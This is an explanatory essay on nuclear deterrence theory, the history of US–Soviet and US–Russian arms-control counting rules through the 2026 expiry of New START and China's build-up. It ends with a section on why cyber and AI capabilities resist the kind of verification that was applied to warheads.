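# Nuclear deterrence and the balance of power in the age of AI and cyber weapons

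## How is nuclear deterrence supposed to work?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of holding nuclear weapons to persuade an adversary not to act, by making the adversary expect to lose more than it would gain. It shaped relations between the United States and the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no state has used one in war since August 1945. Many strategists credit deterrence for that, though others point to a moral taboo on the weapons, or to luck.

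Most deterrence theory dates from the late 1940s to the mid-1960s, when American analysts were thinking about bombers and missiles that a rival could observe and, with some effort, count. Their central worry was that one side might gain by striking first. Cyber weapons (software that breaks into or disables an adversary's computers) and artificial intelligence (AI) are harder to observe and change faster, and strategists disagree about how much of the old reasoning still applies.

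### Punishment, denial and credibility

A state can try to deter by denial, which means convincing the attacker that the attack will fail, or by punishment, which means threatening harm that outweighs whatever the attack wins. Theorists often write the attacker's calculation as an inequality. The attacker holds back if

p × C > q × B

where p is the probability that the defender carries out the threat, C is the cost to the attacker if that happens, q is the chance that the attack succeeds and B is the value of success. Denial lowers q. Punishment works through p and C.

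Denial is hard against nuclear weapons because a defence of cities has to be almost perfect. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives the example of an air defence with an even chance of saving Chicago from one very large bomb. Those odds are inadequate for a city, but an imperfect defence could be enough for a bomber base or a missile field, because retaliation requires only a fraction of the force. Most nuclear strategy has therefore relied on punishment and used defences mainly to protect the means of retaliation.

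Deterrence by punishment requires capability, the physical means of inflicting C, and credibility, the adversary's belief in p. Nuclear weapons make C enormous, so most of the argument is about p. A government might well retaliate after losing its own cities, but an adversary may reasonably doubt its promise to fight a nuclear war for an ally, since keeping that promise would invite its own destruction. The United States stationed troops in Europe partly as a "trip wire" to counter such doubts, because a Soviet invasion would have involved Americans from the start, regardless of what Washington wanted by then.

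### The difficulty of striking second

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued against the assumption, held by many Western politicians and commentators of the 1950s, that deterrence would be automatic once both sides had the bomb. Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at RAND, an American research organisation that did much of the early work on nuclear strategy. His essay relies on a distinction that the whole field now uses, between a first strike and a second-strike capability. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they are used. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing such an attack. Only a second-strike capability deters, because a state has no reason to fear a force that its surprise attack would destroy.

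The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers sat at ten separate bases in very strong shelters, the chance of one of them surviving an attack would be around one in a million. Cost also favoured the attacker. An unprotected squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers, might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing some 16 million could destroy it. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the squadron cost about ten times as much as the missiles needed to destroy it.

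Survival is only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter lists for a retaliatory force. The force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. A weapon that does well at one hurdle often does badly at another. Submarines are likely to survive an attack but are hard to send orders to. Missiles small enough to hide or move easily have less room for the decoys that help them get past defences. The danger was less close than the essay implied, because the Soviet missile force of the early 1960s was much smaller than many Americans had feared, but the list of hurdles does not depend on that forecast.

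### Why vulnerable forces create pressure to shoot first

Wohlstetter noted that a government might strike first without wanting war, because waiting looked riskier. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how each side's fear of being attacked might increase the other's. He starts with a householder with a gun who meets a burglar with a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to shoot, and each knows that the other may have the same fear.

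Schelling described the problem as a game with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the value to state A, and the second is the value to state B.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both, so two states that trust each other will wait. Now suppose A thinks there is a probability P that B will attack anyway, through error, irrationality or a motive that A has misjudged. Write h for the value of a successful surprise attack (0.5 in the table) and −h for the value of being its victim. If A attacks, it can expect (1 − P)h. If A waits, it can expect (1 − P) − Ph. Waiting is better as long as

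P < 1 − h

When h is 0.5, attacking is the better choice for A only if it thinks B is more likely than not to attack. Vulnerable forces raise h, because the side that shoots first can disarm the other and escape retaliation. At h = 0.9, attacking becomes the better choice once A thinks the chance of an attack by B is just over 10 per cent. B can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to attack even earlier. Survivable forces lower h, because a victim that can retaliate makes a surprise attack less rewarding. If the victim can always retaliate, a surprise attack leaves the attacker no better off than a war that both sides start together, so h falls to 0 and waiting is better unless A is certain that B will attack.

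Schelling had expected mutual fear to multiply, gradually raising the odds of war. In the game, however, each side's suspicion added nothing to the existing danger unless at least one side was above the threshold, in which case both attacked. This implies that a state can gain if its rival can see that it is unable to launch a surprise attack, and may even benefit from paying to improve the rival's warning system. These conclusions assume that both players know the payoffs and probabilities, which real governments rarely do.

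### Cities, forces and mutual assured destruction

Counterforce means attacking an adversary's nuclear forces instead of its cities. This might be more humane in a war, but the ability to do it can also give a country a reason to start one. Accurate missiles that can destroy other missiles are most useful before those missiles launch, so their owner has an incentive to strike first. A weapon that can hit only cities creates no such incentive because it cannot prevent retaliation, and Schelling called such a weapon "profoundly defensive". He therefore wanted both superpowers to have submarines that nobody could find. In his view, the US Navy had to look for ways to detect Soviet submarines in case the Soviets discovered a detection method first, but Americans should hope that the search would fail.

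Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each of two rivals has a secure second-strike capability against the other. Schelling compared it to the old practice of exchanging hostages, with whole populations held. It does not require equal numbers of weapons. By Schelling's arithmetic, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

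Larger arsenals can be safer than small ones. Suppose a state needs about 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs a little over 200. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Schelling thought this example too simple to justify an arms race. It also assumes one warhead per missile, whereas a missile that carries ten can threaten several targets, which shifts the advantage back towards the attacker. But the example shows why reducing arsenals does not automatically make deterrence more stable.

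### What "strategic stability" means

Strategists use "strategic stability" as a loose term for the state of affairs they want. Its core is crisis stability, which means that no side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, even in a crisis. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability* traces the idea to the dilemma of how to deter major aggression without making an unwanted nuclear war more likely in a crisis. Many authors also include arms race stability, the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. The two are connected because a government that fears for its forces in a crisis will want more of them beforehand.

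Carnegie Endowment (2013) treats that pair as the narrowest of three usages. A broader one covers the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest describes peaceful and harmonious relations in a region or the world. The US government has mostly kept to the narrow usage. Russian officials have used all three, and Chinese officials have sometimes denied that the term applies to China, arguing that it presupposes a rough nuclear balance. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) attributes the narrow wording to Edward Warner, an American negotiator of New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, and notes that it closely follows an earlier joint statement by Washington and Moscow. The two governments therefore once agreed on a definition, though they have since used the term to mean different things.

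### Threats that leave something to chance

When both sides have secure nuclear forces and any nuclear attack would bring ruin on the attacker, a threat to launch one over a limited invasion or a blockade is hard to believe. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state deliberately raises the risk of a nuclear war that neither side wants. Similarly, a passenger in a rowboat who says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" will not convince anybody, but one who starts rocking the boat may, because it could then capsize whether or not anyone wants it to.

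In Schelling's account, a state can threaten an opponent by raising the risk of a general war that neither government would choose. It does this whenever it puts forces on alert, sends troops into a disputed area or fights a limited war. General war could then start through false alarms, misread intentions, panic or orders carried out by people on the spot. A threat of a one-in-twenty risk of catastrophe is easier to believe than a threat of certain catastrophe, and if it fails, the state that made it still has a 19-in-20 chance of avoiding general war. Schelling described the brink as a slope that gets steeper as one walks down it, where nobody knows exactly when they will lose their footing. The threat works only if the danger is real, and the state that creates the danger also faces it.

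According to the stability-instability paradox, if both sides are confident that nuclear war will not happen, they may feel freer to fight at lower levels. Wilson Center's *Tripolar Instability* (2023) lists this among the Cold War risks that the confrontations over Ukraine and Taiwan are bringing back. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a scholarly roundtable, offers the paradox as one reading of the war in Ukraine: Russia invaded, Western states sent advanced weapons, and each side did serious harm to the other but was afraid to use nuclear weapons.

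The same war also fits Schelling's argument. President Vladimir Putin put Russian nuclear forces on special alert early in the fighting, the Biden administration seriously worried in the autumn of 2022 that Russia would use a battlefield nuclear weapon, and Washington signalled limits on what it would supply. Leaders who were sure that nuclear war could not happen would not have needed such caution. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. The paradox can account for the strikes, but it is less useful for explaining the restraint, which looks more like fear of losing control.

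### What protects each kind of force

**Submarines** are usually considered the most secure part of a nuclear force because they can hide in the open ocean, where an attacker would have to find them before it could destroy them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that US submarines carry about 970 of the country's 1,770 deployed warheads. Britain has four missile submarines and keeps one at sea with about 40 warheads. Submarines are easy targets in port, however, and difficult to reach by radio when they are under water.

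**Silos** are underground launchers with thick protective walls. Their locations are known, so they depend on hardness and numbers for protection. An aiming error of two or three miles makes little difference against a large city but will usually spare a silo, so silos become more vulnerable as missiles become more accurate. The United States has 400 intercontinental missiles in silos with one warhead on each, so an attacker must use at least one warhead for every warhead it hopes to destroy.

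**Mobile missiles** travel on large trucks, so an attacker has to know where they are at the moment of the strike. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not. Wohlstetter pointed out that keeping nuclear weapons dispersed and on the move in peacetime raises the risk of accidents and makes the weapons harder to control from the centre.

**Bombers** are vulnerable on the ground. Dispersing them to many airfields helps, and so does warning, if the crews can take off in time. In 1956 American bombers spent only about 4 per cent of their hours in the air. Commanders can launch bombers on an uncertain warning and call them back, which they can't do with missiles. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers parked at their bases. By Kristensen and Korda's count, the fleet shrank from about 67 to about 60, and Russia spread many of the rest across other bases.

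### Command and control

All of these weapons depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, people, networks and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders a launch. Infrared satellites give the first warning by detecting the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars later track the missile. Russia and the United States require two independent methods to detect an attack before they authorise retaliation, so that a fault in one kind of sensor does not start a war. China appears to be building a similar system. The US Defense Department reported in 2025 that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes.

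Officers at command centres then judge whether the warning is genuine and inform whoever has the authority to order a launch. That person needs secure links to advisers and a way to prove that the order is authentic. Communications networks carry the order to submarine, missile and bomber crews, who check it against their own procedures before acting. Wohlstetter saw in 1958 that an enemy might jam the links or destroy the centres, leaving a state unable to retaliate even if all its missiles survived.

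An intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive, so some states prepare for launch on warning, a policy of launching their own missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands. This prevents the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but leaders must decide within minutes, based on sensor data, whether to launch weapons that nobody can recall.

### The nine nuclear-armed states

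Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in total in January 2026. Their estimates for each state are below. The military stockpile excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
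| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles kept at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, and it has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. SIPRI notes that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile.

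Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. The estimates of deployed Chinese and Indian warheads are very uncertain, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Britain stopped publishing the size of its stockpile in 2021. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal and announced that France would stop publishing its numbers too.

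## Did counting weapons keep the Cold War stable?

The United States and the Soviet Union could each see much of what the other had built. Missile silos are large holes in the ground, missile submarines have to leave a shipyard, and heavy bombers park on airfields. From the early 1960s, analysts could count these launchers in satellite photographs without the other side's permission. They could count a submarine's launch tubes in port, though they might lose track of the submarine at sea. Arms-control treaties call satellites and similar methods "national technical means".

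Warheads are harder to count. In the 1970s both countries deployed missiles with several warheads, called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), that could each hit a different target. Satellite images cannot show how many of them are under a nose cone.

Explosive yield is harder still to observe, and simply adding it up can mislead. The area that a blast destroys grows with roughly the two-thirds power of the yield, so analysts use "equivalent megatons":

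equivalent megatons = N × Y^(2/3)

where N is the number of warheads and Y is the yield of each in megatons. Eight warheads of 125 kilotons have a combined yield of one megaton, but they count as two equivalent megatons because they would devastate about as much ground as two separate one-megaton bombs.

### The counting rules, from SALT to New START

Washington and Moscow signed five main agreements limiting their long-range nuclear forces. The limits below apply to each side unless the table gives separate figures.

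| Agreement | Launchers | Warheads | How the parties counted warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | US: 1,054 silos, 710 submarine tubes; USSR: 1,618 silos, 950 tubes | No limit | They did not |
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400, falling to 2,250 | No overall limit | Maximum number for each missile type |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 | 6,000 | Fixed number for each missile or bomber type |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | No limit | 1,700–2,200 | Each side used its own definition |
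| New START (2010) | 700 deployed; 800 including non-deployed | 1,550 | Actual number on each missile; one per bomber |

According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the 1972 agreement froze launchers but did not cover bombers or warheads, so both sides could enlarge their forces by putting multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) on existing missiles. Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate the agreement, later argued that nobody could count AI capabilities the way negotiators had counted launchers.

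The SALT II negotiators found a way to account for warheads that neither side could see. Each side could monitor the other's flight tests, so they agreed that if one missile of a type had flown with MIRVs, every launcher for that type would count as a MIRV launcher, regardless of what was in it. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) capped MIRV missile launchers at 1,200, with no more than 820 for land-based intercontinental missiles. Both governments promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. The Soviet Union also agreed to alter 31 tanker aircraft to look different from bombers. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but later negotiators kept many of its methods.

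START I (the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) set a total for warheads, but the official count did not always match the real number. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), each party counted the other's launchers and multiplied by an agreed number of warheads for each type. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even though it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. The Moscow Treaty had no counting rules, and the United States included weapons stored at bomber bases while Russia left them out.

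New START came closest to a real count. Each side declared its totals twice a year and notified the other when missiles moved or changed status. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifying number. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) describes 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at operational bases and eight at sites that held only non-deployed systems. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads but had to let the inspectors count them.

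Ten inspections cannot cover hundreds of missiles, but they make cheating risky. If a government secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles and inspectors checked ten at random, they would have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of finding none of the altered missiles. Bombers remained a weak point because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on them, which left inspectors with no warheads to count. Negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead.

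### How much destruction was enough?

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wanted a standard for deciding how many weapons the country needed. His *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (McNamara, 1967) defined "assured destruction" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, or combination of aggressors, even after a surprise first strike. His department first set the threshold for unacceptable damage at 25 to 30 per cent of the Soviet population and two-thirds of Soviet industry, then lowered it to 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry.

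The State Department's *Editorial Note* on these criteria gives the estimates behind them. If 100 one-megaton-equivalent warheads reached the Soviet Union, they would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. With 200, deaths would rise to 21 per cent and industrial destruction to 72 per cent. Beyond that, each extra warhead would do less additional damage. The thresholds therefore partly reflected a judgement about when further spending stopped being worthwhile. Nobody had shown that Soviet leaders would be deterred by 20 per cent deaths but not by 10.

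They also did not determine the size of the American force. In 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. More than 2,200 weapons were on alert. Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser at the time, as saying that McNamara chose 1,000 Minutemen because Congress would find the number acceptably large. The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000.

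### What survives an attack

Assured destruction depends on the weapons that remain after a first strike. If an attacker aims n warheads at each of N silos, and each warhead has a probability k of destroying its target, the average number of surviving silos is

survivors = N × (1 − k)^n

If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 100 silos, and k, the chance that one warhead destroys its silo, is 80 per cent, each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of surviving, so four are left on average. If k is 60 per cent, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and 16 are left. A modest change in accuracy or hardness therefore makes a fourfold difference to the retaliatory force. With k at 80 per cent, the defender could double the number of surviving silos by building another 100, if the attacker aimed two warheads at each of those as well, or by strengthening the existing silos enough to lower k to about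 72 per cent.

Schelling's point that a few safe weapons can match many vulnerable ones holds here too. At k = 80 per cent, 1,000 silos would leave about 40 missiles, fewer than a force of 50 on hidden submarines. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on the 1968 budget made a similar comparison in dollars. Over ten years, a thousand pounds of payload in the inventory cost $4.5 million on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris, the submarine missile. But after a heavy Soviet attack, each thousand pounds still usable would have cost $62 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris.

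The same arithmetic shows why MIRVs give an advantage to the side that strikes first. Suppose two rivals each have 100 silo missiles with one warhead apiece, and k is 80 per cent. If one side fires everything at the other's silos, it destroys about 80 missiles and has none left, while its victim has 20. If every missile instead carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two warheads at each of the 100 silos by firing only 20 missiles. The victim is left with about four missiles carrying 40 warheads, and the attacker with 80 missiles carrying 800. The two sides were equal before the attack, so a treaty guaranteeing equal totals would not have removed the incentive to strike first.

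This calculation overstates the attacker's chances. It treats each shot as independent, although a guidance fault could make both warheads miss and the first explosion could destroy the second warhead. It also assumes that the victim doesn't launch on warning and has no submarines. Even if the calculation were right, forty warheads on forty cities would be a catastrophe for the attacker. But the incentive to strike first still worried American negotiators, so in START I they obtained a separate cap of 1,540 warheads on heavy intercontinental missiles, which halved the number on the Soviet missiles they feared most. The Moscow Treaty and New START had no such cap.

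### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Before satellites, American estimates of Soviet forces were often badly wrong. In the mid-1950s, US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range bombers within a few years, and politicians warned of a "bomber gap". The Soviets never built that many. McNamara's memorandum put the Soviet force at no more than 165 heavy bombers in 1966, when the United States had 600.

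The "missile gap" followed. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, analysts compared the missiles the United States had scheduled with those they expected the Soviet Union to build. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum, lists earlier forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missiles for mid-1961. The Army and Navy had expected 50, the CIA 150, and the Air Force, which wanted the most missiles for itself, 200.

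In September 1961 the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies, made a "sharp downward revision" to the estimate of Soviet missile strength. The encyclopaedia article *Missile gap* gives the new figure as no more than 25. The early Soviet missiles needed large launchers that would have been easy to see from space, and satellite photographs showed no sign of a big programme. This revision is probably the best evidence that counting helped to keep the peace, because it removed a false reason to fear a Soviet first strike. However, it involved no treaty and did not stop the American build-up, which continued to 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

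Later forecasts were too low. McNamara's memorandum projected between 660 and 1,000 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers for 1971. When SALT I froze the numbers in 1972, the Soviet Union had 1,618 silos, including some under construction. Satellites could show existing silos, but not how many more silos Soviet leaders intended to build. A treaty ceiling helps because it gives planners a number for the future as well as the present.

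### Did it matter who was ahead?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) and *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that once both sides had a secure second-strike capability, any further advantage was meaningless. In earlier wars a state generally had to defeat the enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's society, so superior forces protected the people behind them. With nuclear weapons, even the losing side can destroy the other's cities. Having more warheads does not change this, so Jervis expected the outcome of a crisis to depend on which government cared more about it and would run greater risks.

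Some of McNamara's figures support Jervis. His memorandum estimated that if the United States struck first in 1971, the Soviet response would still kill 28 per cent of Americans, or more than 50 million people. He rejected a programme to keep American deaths very low in any war because it would be extremely expensive and probably would not work.

Yet in the same memorandum McNamara kept "damage limiting", the ability to reduce the harm an enemy could do, as a goal alongside assured destruction. He wrote that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a potential first-strike threat. He also calculated that if Moscow spent heavily on missile defences and MIRVs, a cautious Soviet planner might conclude that an American first strike would leave Soviet missiles able to kill less than 10 per cent of Americans.

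Brendan Green, Austin Long and Francis Gavin have argued that this was typical, and that Washington never really accepted mutual vulnerability. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Long and Green described American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines and mobile missiles, and concluded that these had succeeded more often than most scholars believed. Much of this work was secret, so it did not appear in treaty counts. Gavin, a historian, has emphasised the role of allies. An American president who hoped to limit the damage from Soviet retaliation could more credibly promise to defend West Germany or Japan, which would give those countries less reason to build their own bombs.

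Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), presented arms control as part of the competition, with American officials trying to steer it towards areas where the United States had the advantage. American briefing notes on SALT I, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), fit this account. Washington had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was still adding them. The notes defended SALT I's freeze on launchers on the grounds that a larger Soviet lead in launchers might soon threaten the American "advantage in weapons", which came from MIRVs.

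Jervis knew that American policy did not follow his advice and criticised it for that reason in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). Showing that Washington sought superiority therefore doesn't refute him, since governments can spend heavily on something useless. The evidence about submarines is a more serious problem, because his argument assumes that both sides could retaliate. If the US Navy could find Soviet submarines, the official count of Soviet launchers overstated what Moscow could rely on. But a president considering a first strike would have needed the Navy to find nearly all of them at once, and no president acted as if that were possible.

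Counting weapons probably did more to restrain the arms race than to prevent a first strike. Each side had over 10,000 strategic warheads before START I, and New START's limit was more than 80 per cent lower. Even this reduction owes a lot to the end of the Cold War, and critics of New START argued in 2010 that Russia would have cut its forces without a treaty. Each side was discouraged from striking first because it expected enough of the other's weapons to survive and be used in retaliation. Their survival depended on hiding and protecting them as well as on their number.

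### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian strategic forces without a binding limit for the first time since 1972. By then most of its verification had stopped. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own.

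President Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but the Trump administration never formally replied. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes that Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty on the day the limits expired, and that six days later Russian officials said they would stay within them as long as the United States did.

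Each government can still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers, but neither can now check how many warheads are on a particular missile. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the United States had lost the declared totals, the breakdown by base, the notifications and the chance to look inside up to ten missiles a year. American officials were highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the 1,550-warhead limit for part of the year. National technical means can therefore still give a fairly good estimate, though not an exact one.

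A larger worry is "uploading", which means putting stored warheads on missiles that have room for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, written as the treaty expired, estimates what each side could add:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically; 800–900 at most | 200–300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

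Uploading everything could nearly double both deployed arsenals, though the Federation considers this highly unlikely. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Assessing Strategic Risks after the Expiration of New START*, warns of a massive increase within months that nobody could observe. That warning seems too strong for the American force. Bombers could be loaded in days or weeks, but submarines would have to return to port in turn over many months, and filling empty silos would probably take several years. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, has cautioned that Russia could move faster if a race began. Uploading would also make American silos more tempting targets, because an attacker could then destroy three warheads with one or two of its own.

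### Three large nuclear powers

The Cold War treaties compared two forces of similar size. China's stockpile is still much smaller than the American or Russian one, but the gap in launchers is smaller. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) gives the following numbers of deployed missiles and bombers. The American and Russian totals are the last the two governments exchanged, in September 2022, and the Chinese submarine and bomber figures are Lewis's own estimates.

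| | Land-based intercontinental missiles | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 396 | 220 | 43 | 659 |
| Russia | 310 | about 160 | up to 70 | 540 |
| China (2025) | 400 | up to 72 | about 20 | about 492 |

China would have about 642 if it loaded every launcher.

Two rivals can agree to have equal numbers of weapons, but three cannot each have as many as the other two combined. If their arsenals are A, B and C, this would require A = B + C, B = A + C and C = A + B. Adding the equations gives A + B + C = 2(A + B + C), which is possible only if all three have none. In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress warned that the United States would soon face two nuclear peers at once, and argued that the country should decide what forces it needed before agreeing to new limits.

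The difficulty of this problem depends on what the weapons are for. McNamara's standard already covered a "combination of aggressors". To meet it against two countries, the United States would need enough surviving weapons to devastate both, perhaps twice as many as for one. Counterforce, which means destroying the enemy's missiles before they launch, requires more. Aiming two warheads at each of Russia's 310 land-based missiles takes 620 warheads. China has 550 launchers for such missiles, and an attacker who could not tell which were empty would have to aim at all of them, which takes another 1,100. The total of 1,720 is almost the entire deployed American arsenal of about 1,770, and many of the launchers are mobile and might have moved by the time the warheads arrived. Someone who agrees with Jervis would therefore see a need for a much smaller American response to China's build-up than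 someone who wants counterforce against both countries.

China has refused to join negotiations on limits, arguing that its force is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Russia says that any wider agreement must include Britain and France. Uncertainty about China's arsenal is producing guesses that recall the missile gap. *Nuclear powers scramble for high ground after arms treaty expires* (Zamora, Kua and Lee, 2026) reports a US forecast that China could have 1,500 warheads by 2035. Charles Richard, a retired admiral who once commanded US nuclear forces, advised senators to double or triple whatever figure the intelligence agencies gave them. The growth is real this time, since satellites have photographed the new silos, but the photographs cannot show how many contain missiles.

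Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. As of December they were still not negotiating limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis suggests that all three pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. None of them would have to give anything up, and satellites could be used to verify compliance. Like SALT I, however, the pledge would cap launchers and leave each country free to add warheads.

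## Why can cyber and AI capabilities not be counted like warheads?

In his last years, Henry Kissinger argued that AI lacked the quality that had made limits on nuclear weapons possible. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021) that nuclear technology "was large and could be counted". He was discussing *The Age of AI* (2021), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher.

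*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear weapon requires uranium enrichment and other heavy industry, and produces a physical object. Washington and Moscow could therefore check some of what the other had, and they accepted limits where they could check. AI is digital, its main advances happen in people's minds and in laboratories, and outsiders have trouble seeing where it is deployed. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead the development of AI, which also changes too fast for negotiations as slow as those of the Cold War.

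This makes it hard to say who is ahead, or whether being ahead matters. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher ask in their book, "At what point does superiority cease to be meaningful in terms of performance?" Gardels quotes this in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, along with a question about how far behind a country could be before it mattered in an all-out crisis. Nuclear planners could at least attempt an answer because they could estimate how much damage a given number of weapons would do, as McNamara's department did for assured destruction. Nobody has a similar way to estimate the damage that software would do.

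Negotiators had to invent rules and inspections before anyone could count warheads, but they could start with launchers, which satellites could photograph and which could carry only so many warheads. Cyber and AI capabilities have no equivalent of launchers from which to start a count.

### One missile and one exploit

A capability is opaque when a rival cannot observe or reliably estimate it. Opacity has several causes, which are easiest to see by comparing a missile with an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to make a computer do something its owner does not want.

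| | One missile in a silo | One exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Physical form | A large object in a fixed place | A file that fits on a memory stick |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Security testers can use the same code |
| Copying | Every copy needs a factory | Copies cost almost nothing |
| Effect | Flight tests give a good estimate | Uncertain until someone uses it on the real target |
| Dependence on the target | Hardening or defences may reduce the damage | Fails completely if the target lacks the flaw |
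| Rate of change | Can stay in service for decades | May stop working after one software update |
| Owner | A government | A government, a company or a criminal |

Physical weapons have properties that inspectors can measure, even when two weapons look the same. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the SS-20 and SS-25, two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. A treaty signed in 1987 banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Software gives off no such signal, and even an inspector with a complete copy of an AI model could not establish what harm it might do, because methods for working out what happens inside a model are not mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

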